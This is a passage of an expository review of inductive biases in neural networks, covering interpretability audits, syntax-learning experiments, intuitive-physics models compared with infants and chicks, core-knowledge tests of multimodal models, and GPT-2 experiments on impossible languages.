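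The labels used for checking need to be reliable too. Many concept bottlenecks now learn from labels from another AI model. Debole and colleagues report that these bottlenecks often match or outperform those trained on expert labels at their main task, but their concepts are less accurate. An auditor who reuses the machine-written labels would miss any mistakes the network had copied from them. In Debole and colleagues' experiments, adding expert labels for as little as 1% of the data made the concepts more accurate.

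### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a network's output that the named variables explain. Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that high coverage doesn't guarantee that the named variables are the right ones.

Auditors should also exclude unlabelled variables when they measure coverage. Steerling-8B's headline coverage figure includes them. One way to measure coverage is to keep the labelled variables, hold everything else at its average value and count how often the network makes the same decision as before. Average values are usually safer than zeros, because the variables may never have been zero in training.

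### Stability under new data

A bias that helps with familiar data can hurt performance on other data. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to prepare networks to calculate remainders. In each task, a network saw 20 numbers between 0 and 99 with their remainders after division by a hidden divisor. After one update, it had to predict the remainders for other numbers.

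The networks practised with divisors from 1 to 20. An LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one piece at a time, had an average squared error of 0.03 on these divisors when the numbers were in binary. With divisors from 21 to 40, its error was 99. That was worse than the same design did after one update from random weights (48), and worse than guessing the average remainder every time (about 80). Graphs of a similar network show it fitting patterns like those it had practised, even when the examples clearly pointed to a different one.

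### An invented audit from start to finish

Suppose a newspaper uses a network to decide whether each article goes on the sports page. The network's developers claim that a variable V represents whether an article is about sport, and that the network relies mainly on V to decide. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditors collect 1,000 articles that were not used in training: 250 about men's sport, 250 about women's sport and 500 about other subjects. The auditors set the required results in advance.

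| Test | Result for V | Comparison | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | identifies sport in 92% of articles | best of 1,000 random directions: 70% | lead of 15 points | pass |
| Use | swapping V changes 78% of decisions | equally large random changes: 2% | at least 50% | pass |
| Label | tells men's sport from women's 74% of the time | guessing: 50% | at most 55% | fail |
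| Coverage | V alone reproduces 81% of decisions | always giving the same answer: 50% | at least 75% | pass |
| New data | identifies sport in 64% of social media posts | best random direction: 62% | lead of 15 points | fail |

To test whether the network uses V, the auditors take the 450 sports articles that the network sent to the sports page and replace V with its value from a cookery article. The network then sends 351 of them (78%) elsewhere.

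For the label test, the auditors use only the 500 sports articles. They classify an article as men's sport if V is above 0.85 and as women's sport if it is below, a cut-off they chose using other articles. This is correct for 200 of the 250 articles about men's sport and 170 of the 250 about women's sport, or 74% overall.

This extra information affects the network's decisions. It sends 96% of the articles on men's sport to the sports page, but only 84% of those on women's sport. When the auditors set V in the articles on women's sport to its average value for men's sport, the network sends 94% of them to the sports page, so most of the gap comes from V.

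The claim about V partly fails the audit. V helps the network recognise sport in newspaper articles, but it also carries information about gender and barely works on social media posts. The developers can still make the narrower claim that V mixes "sport" and "men's sport" and that the network relies on it for newspaper articles. If they built V in, they could correct its labels, retrain the network and repeat every test. If they found V in a finished network, they could look for separate directions for sport and gender and test each one.

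### Training on data that fit two rules

An audit of a bias should also identify its source. Researchers can train a network on data that fit two rules equally well, then test it on cases where the rules predict different outputs. If it follows one rule over the other, the cause must be something other than the training data, such as the network's architecture, initial weights or objective.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used this method in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* to study how networks form English questions. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?", a network can move either the first auxiliary or the main verb's auxiliary. For "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the main-verb rule correctly gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that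 children rarely hear questions of this kind but still learn the main-verb rule, so they must have an inborn preference for rules based on the structure of phrases.

The networks learned from artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 75 words. They had to either copy a statement or turn it into a question. In training, they copied statements like the one about dancing zebras, so this type of sentence was familiar, but they never saw one turned into a question. When they were later asked to do so, the first word of the answer showed which rule a network had followed.

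A preference for the main-verb rule might apply only to questions, so the researchers added a second task in which the network changes verbs from the past to the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a network that matches verbs to the nearest noun would write "swim".

Most of the networks were sequential: they read and wrote one word at a time. Others were tree-structured and combined words into phrases and phrases into sentences, following a diagram of each sentence's grammar that the researchers supplied. The table shows how often each type followed the rule based on phrase structure, using the median of 100 runs.

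| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (sequential) | 2% | 4% |
| GRU (another sequential design) | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM, a sequential design meant to favour phrase structure | 5% | 5% |
| GRU with brackets marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured, with wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured, with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

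The GRU with attention shows why the second task was necessary. Its results on questions alone would suggest a strong bias towards phrase structure. The failure of ON-LSTM shows that a network doesn't necessarily have the bias its designers intended.

To acquire the bias, the network needed correct trees that also controlled the order of its calculations. Wrong trees didn't produce the bias, and neither did marking the correct phrases with brackets in the text. This is a good demonstration that architecture can create a bias, but the researchers had to supply the grammar of every sentence, so it doesn't explain how a learner could discover that grammar.

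Training data could also override the tree-structured network's preference. When McCoy and colleagues added questions that fit only one of the rules, both tree-structured and sequential networks learned whichever rule the questions supported.

Random variation was large in some designs. One simple sequential network followed the main-verb rule from 17% to 90% of the time, depending on its initial weights and the order of its training examples. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the design favored the rule or that it didn't.

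### What later studies changed

McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax from text as people do may require an architecture with grammatical structure built in. The first results for transformers were consistent with this. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) used the same question task and found that transformers preferred rules based on word order. In 2023, however, Murty and colleagues reported that transformers could switch to the main-verb rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training examples.

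Ahuja and colleagues noticed that these studies had used different objectives. The earlier ones scored only the question that the network produced, while Murty and colleagues used the language-modelling objective, which scores the prediction of every word in both the statement and the question. With this objective, transformers followed the main-verb rule about 75% of the time on average across five runs, and some runs reached 100%. A GRU also learned the rule with this objective but not with the older one. So the poor results of sequential networks in 2020 were partly due to the objective, and the conclusion that such networks need built-in trees was too strong.

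The objective is only part of the explanation, though. Three of five runs of a deeper transformer learned the main-verb rule perfectly even when scored only on the question. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that phrase structure describes whole sentences most simply, even if moving the first auxiliary is a simpler way to form a question. Their evidence is a correlation, with transformers tending to generalize according to phrase structure on datasets where a grammar based on it gave the best balance of simplicity and fit.

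Architecture can still help when no one supplies trees. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested phrases, because the phrase that began last has to end first. Some of these networks showed a clear bias toward the main-verb rule after training only on words. One produced 32% of the questions entirely correctly, compared with about 0% for most earlier networks. The tree-structured network of 2020 reached 69%, but only when given the correct trees.

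### Varying architecture, weights and data

Researchers can separate the possible sources of a bias with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several choices. Bencomo and colleagues did this with 430 networks, varying the architecture, starting weights and data format.

In one task, a network saw five examples of each of 20 handwritten characters and then had to recognise new examples. Guessing would give 5% accuracy. Some networks started from random weights, while others started from weights meta-learned on many alphabets or only on ancient ones.

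| Starting weights | Convolutional network | Transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74% | 12% | 62 points |
| Prepared on all training alphabets | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Prepared on ancient alphabets only | 90% | 55% | 34 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The effect of the architecture depends on the starting weights. Architecture would seem decisive to researchers who compared the two designs only from random weights, but almost irrelevant to those who used only the best-prepared weights. Changing one choice at a time is therefore informative only if researchers repeat the change under different settings of the others.

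The format of the data also made less difference with prepared weights in another task, where networks learned rules about coloured shapes from pictures or from strings of binary digits. After five examples, accuracy across architectures and formats ranged from 64% to 73% with random weights and from 82% to 86% with prepared weights.

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights. The table supports this for tasks similar to those in the preparation, but architecture mattered much more when the alphabets were less similar. Their meta-learning method also learned how much to change each weight during an update, so the benefit didn't come only from the initial weights.

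Researchers can isolate the effect of data by changing only a network's training examples. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fitted only the main-verb rule to their original 100,000. The transformer then learned that rule perfectly, and their search no longer found a selection of heads that followed the first-auxiliary rule. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies the same idea to Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese. It uses two training sets of equal length for each language, one with sentences that support phrase structure over word order and one without them.

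These experiments can trace a particular preference to a particular choice, but they don't provide a general way to predict a new design's bias. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers still can't precisely describe how architectures' biases differ except by training and testing the architectures.

### What an audit cannot show

No audit can show that the concepts on its list are the only ones that matter. The invented audit found information about gender because the auditors thought to look for it. V could also distinguish professional from amateur sport, and none of the five tests would have revealed this. Even if the list were complete, the named variables could still have leakage.

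The same limit applies when researchers test a network against two rules. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on speech addressed to children and found that the way they formed questions varied considerably with the particular auxiliaries in the sentence. Earlier discussions had rarely considered a rule that depends on the particular auxiliaries. Averaging over all the auxiliaries could make these networks look as if they weakly preferred one of the two standard rules.

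Researchers can at least count the answers that fit neither rule. Most of the networks McCoy and colleagues tested began more than 98% of their questions with one of the two expected auxiliaries. This makes a completely different strategy unlikely, but a third rule could still match one of the first two on every test sentence.

A failed search doesn't prove that something is absent. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with one attention head per layer. The models followed the main-verb rule about 70% of the time, but the search found no set of heads that followed either rule consistently. The models might have used an unlisted rule, or used the main-verb rule in a form that switching off heads couldn't isolate.

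A variable that passes on all of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to inputs of the kind the auditors sampled. Nobody has a proof, like those for equivariance, that a variable means "sport" for every possible input.

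## Must machines be given knowledge of objects and physics?

Some psychologists think that human infants are born with knowledge of objects. Elizabeth Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis proposes that humans have a few early, evolved systems for objects, number, space and agents. Marcus took several of his candidates for what to build into AI from her research. If infants need this built-in knowledge, machines might need it too. Researchers have tested the idea with networks whose input is already divided into objects and with networks that receive only video.

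### What infants expect

Infants can't describe their expectations, so psychologists measure how long infants look at things. In the usual method, called violation of expectation, researchers show an infant two scenes that are as similar as possible, except that one is physically impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, the researchers infer that it violated their expectations.

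In a classic experiment, an object passes behind a screen, reappears in a gap and then passes behind a second screen. In the impossible version, the object goes behind the first screen and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) report in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* that infants look longer at the impossible version by two and a half months of age.

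Psychologists disagree about what looking time shows. An infant might look longer at a display because it contains more movement or seems less familiar, without expecting objects to follow continuous paths. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, note that researchers usually get infants used to similar displays before the test, but that this only partly solves the problem.

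Even if infants expect continuity at that age, they may have learned to. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, equate 868 hours of video with about three months of waking experience. At that rate, an infant of two and a half months has been awake for about 720 hours. Infants' expectations also keep changing. According to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*, infants of around six months make different predictions for rigid bodies, soft bodies and liquids, and their understanding of collisions, support and containment changes several times in the first year.

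### PLATO: a network that receives objects

Piloto and colleagues built a network called PLATO around three processes that some psychologists think infants use: picking out objects, tracking them and working out how they interact. It has three corresponding parts:

- The perception module receives a video frame and a set of masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. It compresses each object's appearance into a code of 16 numbers.
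- The object buffer stores the codes from earlier frames and keeps track of which code belongs to which object.
- The dynamics predictor has a separate memory slot for each object. It calculates how the objects affect one another and predicts each object's code in the next frame.

The masks came with the simulated videos, so PLATO didn't have to find the objects or match them from one frame to the next. It still had to learn how objects behave by predicting the next frame in many training videos, none of which showed the specific events in the test.

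The test covered five concepts: continuity, persistence, solidity, inertia and the principle that objects don't spontaneously change their shape or other properties. For continuity, the researchers started with one video of a ball rolling behind two pillars and another of the same scene with no ball. They then swapped segments of the two videos at moments when the ball was out of sight. In one result, the ball vanished behind the first pillar and emerged from behind the second without appearing in between. In the other, a ball appeared only between the pillars. Together, the two impossible videos contained the same frames as the two possible ones, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a network could detect the violation only by relating frames further apart.

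"Surprise" here means prediction error. For PLATO, it was the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels, added up over the whole video. Suppose the two possible videos score 20 and 22 and the two impossible ones score 24 and 25. The network passes because 49 is greater than 42. The researchers also calculated relative surprise, which in this example is

(49 − 42) / (49 + 42) = 0.08.

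Dividing by the sum keeps scenes that are hard to predict, such as those with fast-moving objects, from dominating the average.

PLATO showed strong effects for all five concepts, and training videos equivalent to only 28 hours of visual experience were enough to produce them. It also did well, without further training, on a test other researchers had developed.

For comparison, Piloto and colleagues trained two "flat" versions that used a single code for the whole scene. One had the same number of adjustable weights in its dynamics predictor as PLATO but described each frame with 16 numbers. The other used 128 numbers per frame, as many as eight of PLATO's object codes combined, and had about four million more weights. Neither did better than chance.

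The second flat version rules out a simple lack of capacity as the explanation. But a single code discards the information in the masks about where each object is, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a slot for each object from the benefit of perfect information about which pixels belong together. PLATO has a built-in format for objects, but it learned from the videos that, for example, solid objects don't pass through each other.

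### V-JEPA: a network that receives only video

V-JEPA has no masks or object slots. Yann LeCun tested it with Garrido and colleagues. He had argued against Marcus that none of Marcus's ten candidates had to be innate.

V-JEPA trains on videos with large blocks hidden. An encoder turns the visible parts into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor uses it to predict the representation of the hidden parts. A second encoder, a slowly changing copy of the first, produces the target for this prediction from the full video. Because V-JEPA doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, it can ignore details that are impossible to predict.

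To measure surprise, the researchers show the trained network some frames and have it predict the representation of the next ones:

S = ‖p(f(frames so far)) − g(frames that follow)‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, g is the second encoder, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the prediction is (0.5, 0.2) and the actual representation is (0.4, 0.6), the surprise is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The researchers repeat this throughout the video and average the results. V-JEPA counts as right about a pair of videos if the impossible one has the higher average surprise, so random guessing would score 50%.

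The largest version scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues studied individual properties with a smaller version, which they trained five times and compared with 20 untrained networks:

| Property | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 71% | 54% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72% | 53% |
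| Continuity | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65% | 55% |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Support | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

The untrained networks are an essential control. They scored 58% on support, which shows that some of the videos differ in ways unrelated to physics. Similarly, earlier work had found number-selective units in networks with random weights, which cast doubt on the claim that learning produced such units.

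V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on constant colour, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are hard to interpret because some necessary information, such as whether a cup has a bottom, appears in a separate clip, and V-JEPA can't retain information for longer than a few seconds. The failures on solidity and collisions in GRASP are more informative because they involve objects affecting one another. The researchers suggest that such events may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

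Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to predicting representations instead of pixels. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks, as did the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because VideoMAEv2 had different training data and the language models had to name the impossible video in words. The researchers also chose the number of visible frames that gave each method its best score on each property. With one fixed number, V-JEPA scored lower but still above chance.

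### Learnable by a machine, or learned by infants?

Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge. They are right about machines, at least for the properties that V-JEPA learned, because a network with no built-in concept of objects can learn to predict that a hidden ball still exists.

Evolution could still have built the same expectation into infants, even though a machine can learn it from enough video. V-JEPA's main training collection for the property tests contained about 15 years of video, mostly tutorials on subjects such as cooking. In another experiment, V-JEPA was trained on only 128 hours of these tutorials and still scored more than 70% on every IntPhys property. An infant might see that much in a couple of weeks, but the network went through each video about 2,000 times because the researchers kept the total amount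 of training the same. The choice of videos also mattered, since V-JEPA stayed close to chance when trained only on a collection of short clips of hand movements and similar actions.

A fairer comparison with children would train the model on what they see. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They tested it on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic lighting, natural obstacles and sometimes a moving camera.

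| Network | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | children's head cameras, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | children's head cameras, 472 hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA | online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | mostly internet video, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| Humans | | 96% |

Su and colleagues suggest that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough, and that learners may also need information about their own actions. Their experiment gives no support to the idea that what networks lack is video from a child's point of view. But it also can't show that such video is worse than internet video, because the benchmark is too difficult to distinguish between the four networks. All of them scored between about 46% and 54%, the range that guessing would usually give on 506 pairs of videos.

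The training was also limited. SAYCam covers a small part of what the children saw, and it starts at six months, when infants already have many of the expectations in question. Because the dataset was smaller, Su and colleagues trained their network for 12,000 steps instead of the 60,000 used in the procedure they were following.

### Finding objects in children's video

Aw and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different training task. Their network, BabyZWM, learned from 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. It receives one complete frame and 10% of a second frame, recorded a fraction of a second later, and fills in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows how the scene looks, so the network uses the visible fragments of the second mainly to work out what has moved.

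BabyZWM was trained without object labels, but researchers can use its predictions to find objects. They take a picture of a cup on a table, move a small patch of the cup and let the network predict the rest of the picture. If it predicts that the whole cup moves while the table stays still, the pixels that move together mark out the cup. On a benchmark for finding objects this way, BabyZWM did about as well as some networks trained on large collections of hand-labelled pictures, though slightly worse than the best one.

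A general method of prediction can find objects in the kind of video a child might see, which weakens the case for supplying masks like PLATO's. This result doesn't show that PLATO's separate memory slots are unnecessary, because BabyZWM only has to handle two frames at a time.

The researchers also tested short physical interactions between a hand and one or two objects, such as whether an object moves along with the one supporting it. BabyZWM scored nearly 100% in almost every category. V-JEPA 2 did not when trained on the same children's video, but an ordinary V-JEPA 2, trained on much more video, also scored close to 100%. The children's video evidently contained enough information for this test, but V-JEPA 2 couldn't make good use of it. BabyZWM predicts pixels rather than representations, so predicting representations isn't always better.

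The test is much easier than IntPhys 2. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is, so the network only has to beat a prediction that nothing changes. The network is also shown where the hand ends up. The test doesn't include object permanence, which requires memory over many frames, so it doesn't show whether a network can learn from children's video that hidden objects still exist.

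### Chicks that have seen one object

Researchers can't control everything a human infant sees, but they can with newly hatched chicks, which can walk on their first day and need no parental care. In a 2013 experiment by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness, and each lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one rotating back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks normally imprint on an object like this, becoming attached to it and trying to stay close.

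In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. On most trials, the image of the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before. The chicks still spent more time with the familiar object, so they must have learned something about its shape that applied to new views.

Researchers then gave networks similar experience by recording what an artificial agent would see as it moved around a virtual copy of the chamber. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021), an early study using this approach, found that networks trained without labels were about as useful for predicting the chicks' choices as networks trained with labels. But these networks were trained on both objects from all 12 ranges of angles, whereas each chick had grown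 up with one object shown from one range.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, matched the models' experience more closely to the chicks'. They used vision transformers, which process pictures with attention and have less built-in spatial structure than convolutional networks. They trained them on 80,000 images from one chick's virtual chamber to give similar representations to images that occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other and different representations to other images. The transformers recognised the object from new angles as well as the chicks did. Untrained transformers did worst, and performance improved with more training images. Convolutional networks did about 7% better than the transformers, so the convolutional networks' spatial bias may have helped, but it wasn't necessary.

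The amount of training was also roughly comparable. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal's visual system processes 430,000 images a day, or about three million a week. The transformers went through their 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of eight million.

However, the test was easier for the transformers than for the chicks. The researchers added a final layer and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects to tell them apart. In the main test, these pictures covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The transformers matched the chicks even when the pictures covered only one range, but the layer still learned from labels and from pictures of the unfamiliar object. Without any labels, the transformers did better than chance, which is a weaker result than matching the chicks.

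The training objective also builds in the assumption that a scene usually contains the same things from one moment to the next, because it favours similar representations for successive images. This soft bias towards continuity over time is far more general than a concept of an object, but it is still a helpful starting assumption, so Pandey and colleagues can't use their result to show that an animal could learn about objects without any.

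### Agents that have to act like chicks

In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed the labelled final layer. They tested 312 agents, each a network controlling a virtual body that could move around the chamber, and measured which object each agent stayed close to, as Wood had done with the chicks.

| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
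| Average time near the familiar object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object across new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object when it looked more like the pictures they had trained on. The agents also differed much more from one another than the chicks did, although the agents all had the same architecture and were trained in equally simple surroundings. Pak and colleagues suggest that animals' development leads to a narrower range of outcomes.

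The large gap may have causes other than a lack of knowledge about objects. Earlier work had shown that similar visual networks could learn to recognise the object in these surroundings, so Pak and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in memory, decision-making or action. Part of the explanation may be that all three learning methods rewarded agents for experiences that were new or hard to predict, while an imprinted chick seeks out something familiar. The chick's most important built-in advantage in this experiment could be a drive to stay near the first object it sees, which would probably take up less of the genome's limited capacity than detailed knowledge of objects.

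### Do the largest models lack core knowledge?

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures and video as well as text, have a different kind of experience from chicks or infants. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 of them on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities. They arranged the abilities by when children develop them, following the psychologist Jean Piaget. Here are the scores for some of them, with the two OpenAI models that had the highest overall averages:

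| Ability | Humans | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Continuity | 79% | 63% | 64% |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Working out what someone else can see | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Understanding intentions | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Using tools | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| All 12 abilities | 87% | 69% | 75% |

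The models tended to do worst on abilities that children develop early. Larger models were better at abilities that children develop later, but most of the early abilities improved much less with size, and larger models were worse at working out what someone else can see.

Li and colleagues checked whether right answers reflected understanding by altering 45 of the questions so that the wording stayed the same but the opposite answer became correct. Almost no model did equally well on both versions. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered ones, which suggests they relied on what is usually true of similar pictures.

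These results are convincing evidence of a weakness, but they give less support to the researchers' explanation that the models lack the core knowledge humans are born with. The test covers much more than Spelke's core systems, including mechanical reasoning and tool use, and infants could not answer its multiple-choice questions. The models may also have failed some questions because they didn't use knowledge they had, since adding a short description of the relevant concept to the question raised average accuracy by more than 6%.

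The results also don't show that designers would have to build the knowledge in. *KidVis* (2026) compares models with six-year-old children on a related test of basic visual perception, and newer models do considerably better on it. GPT-4o averaged 40 out of 100, while the 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 averaged 66 and 67. GPT-5 was still uneven, scoring from 48 to 82 on the six abilities tested, and models released since then may do better. The scores don't show which change in design or training produced the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but they do show that a low score in one generation of models is a poor guide to what the next can learn.

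## Does learning language require built-in linguistic biases?

The best-known case for built-in knowledge of language is Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument. The sentences children hear fit many possible rules of grammar, yet children reliably learn the right ones. Chomsky concludes that humans have an innate "universal grammar" that restricts the languages they can learn. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) add that this restriction would explain why children learn so quickly.

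The argument shows that children have some bias, as every learner must, but that bias may not have to be about language. A more general preference, such as one for simple rules or for patterns among neighbouring words, might lead to the same choice. The bias might also be soft, making some languages harder to learn but not impossible.

In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", because they learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as real ones. As Quanta Magazine (2025) puts it, the complaint is that the models learn too well. If they are right, a model's success with English reveals little about how children learn it.

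### Turning English into an impossible language

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the charge by altering English text systematically and training the same kind of network on each version. Here is one sentence with three of the alterations:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
| Shuffled | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
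| Reversed | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Marker placed by counting | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The researchers used GPT-2, which splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf". The shuffled language reorders all sentences with the same number of tokens in the same way, with a different order for each length. In the reversed language, the researchers inserted a marker, R, at a random position before reversing the sentence. In the last version, S replaces the verb's singular ending and comes exactly four words after the verb.

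Each altered language needs its own control. Ordinary English is the control for the shuffled version. The control for the reversed version is English with R in the same places, because a randomly placed marker makes any text harder to predict. In the control for the counting version, the marker comes straight after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf."

The researchers then compared the networks' perplexity on new sentences at many points during training. A perfect predictor would do equally well on English and reversed English. Suppose a tiny language has two equally common sentences, "dogs bark" and "dogs sleep". Read forwards, the first word is certain and the second has a probability of 1/2. Read backwards, the first word has a probability of 1/2 and the second is certain. Each sentence has a total probability of 1/2 in both directions, so a difference in perplexity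 must come from the learner. The same is true of the fixed shuffles. But in one of the other languages, every sentence was put in a new random order, which adds uncertainty that no learner could remove.

### What GPT-2 learned more slowly

Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, with five runs for each language. The text came from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words designed to resemble the language a child is exposed to.

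Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps, and ordinary English had a lower perplexity than any of the shuffled languages throughout. The randomly shuffled language was the hardest to learn, followed by those that shuffled whole sentences in a fixed way. Languages that shuffled tokens only within short stretches were easier to learn, and they got easier as the stretches got shorter. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

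In a closer test of the counting rule, GPT-2 did learn to predict the marker four words after the verb, but less confidently than the control model predicted it right after the verb. GPT-2 did better when the rule counted tokens instead of words, presumably because tokens are its basic units.

They also swapped activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see when the model would choose the plural marker. In both the control and the counting languages, the information that determined the choice was at the subject's position until about the third layer, and then at the position just before the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 training steps, sooner than the models trained on the counting languages. So GPT-2 learned the unnatural rule more slowly but handled it in much the same way.

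### A preference for nearby information

Kallini and colleagues attribute these results to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. GPT-2 learns more easily from text with this property. That would explain why reversal does so little harm, since it keeps neighbouring words together, whereas shuffling a whole sentence scatters them.

Later work tested this preference with artificial languages. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) measures how well a short stretch of text predicts the next symbol. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in that study did worse when short stretches were less informative, even if the language as a whole was equally predictable.

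McInnerney and colleagues separated distance from other properties by interleaving strings. Take two strings, A₁ A₂ A₃ and B₁ B₂ B₃, in which each symbol helps to predict later symbols of the same string. The control language puts one after the other. The test language alternates between them:

A₁ B₁ A₂ B₂ A₃ B₃

The nearest symbol that helps to predict A₂ is now two places back. Interleaving nine strings puts it nine places back. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible loss on all these languages, but it took longer as the distance increased. So in these simple languages, the bias affected how fast the model learned but not how well it eventually did.

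DeBERTa, another transformer, learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls. It fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it. GPT-2's preference may therefore come from its left-to-right objective, although the two models differ in other ways. People also hear sentences one word at a time and have limited memory, so they could share this bias with GPT-2 even if neither has a built-in grammar.

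### Counting or distance?

The preference for nearby information complicates the test of counting. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) points out that the marker is four words from the verb in one language and right next to it in the other. GPT-2 could learn the first language more slowly because of this distance, whether or not the rule involves counting.

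Human languages have many rules that link distant words, but these rules, like the main-verb rule for English questions, depend on phrases. Hunter notes that linguists know of no language with a pattern that only a counting rule can describe.

A fairer test would therefore compare two rules that both separate the marker from the verb. Hunter suggests putting the marker after the verb's object in the second language:

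| Placed by counting four words | Placed after the object |
|---|---|
| She paint the fence without help S | She paint the fence S without help |
| She paint it using two old S brushes | She paint it S using two old brushes |

If models learned the right-hand language more easily when the average distance was the same, they would be biased toward phrases over counting. Kallini and colleagues' comparison can't show such a bias.

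### Eight more languages

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the method to Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian as well as English. They altered each language in six ways and trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The real language was easier for GPT-2 to learn than the altered version in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

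The total combines alterations that had very different effects. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder. Reversing whole sentences made seven of the nine easier, and so did swapping only the first and third tokens. A preference for nearby information doesn't predict much difficulty with either of the last two changes. These results are therefore compatible with that preference, but they count against the view that GPT-2 shares all the biases that make these languages impossible for people.

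Ziv and colleagues also found that perplexity varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for instance, had higher perplexity than every altered version of the other seven languages. This is good evidence that perplexity doesn't separate real languages from impossible ones, but weaker evidence about grammar, because the Wikipedia articles differed in content and dividing text at spaces may put languages with many word forms at a disadvantage. McInnerney and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues that used translations of the same texts. Its models usually learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but some real languages were harder than altered versions of others.

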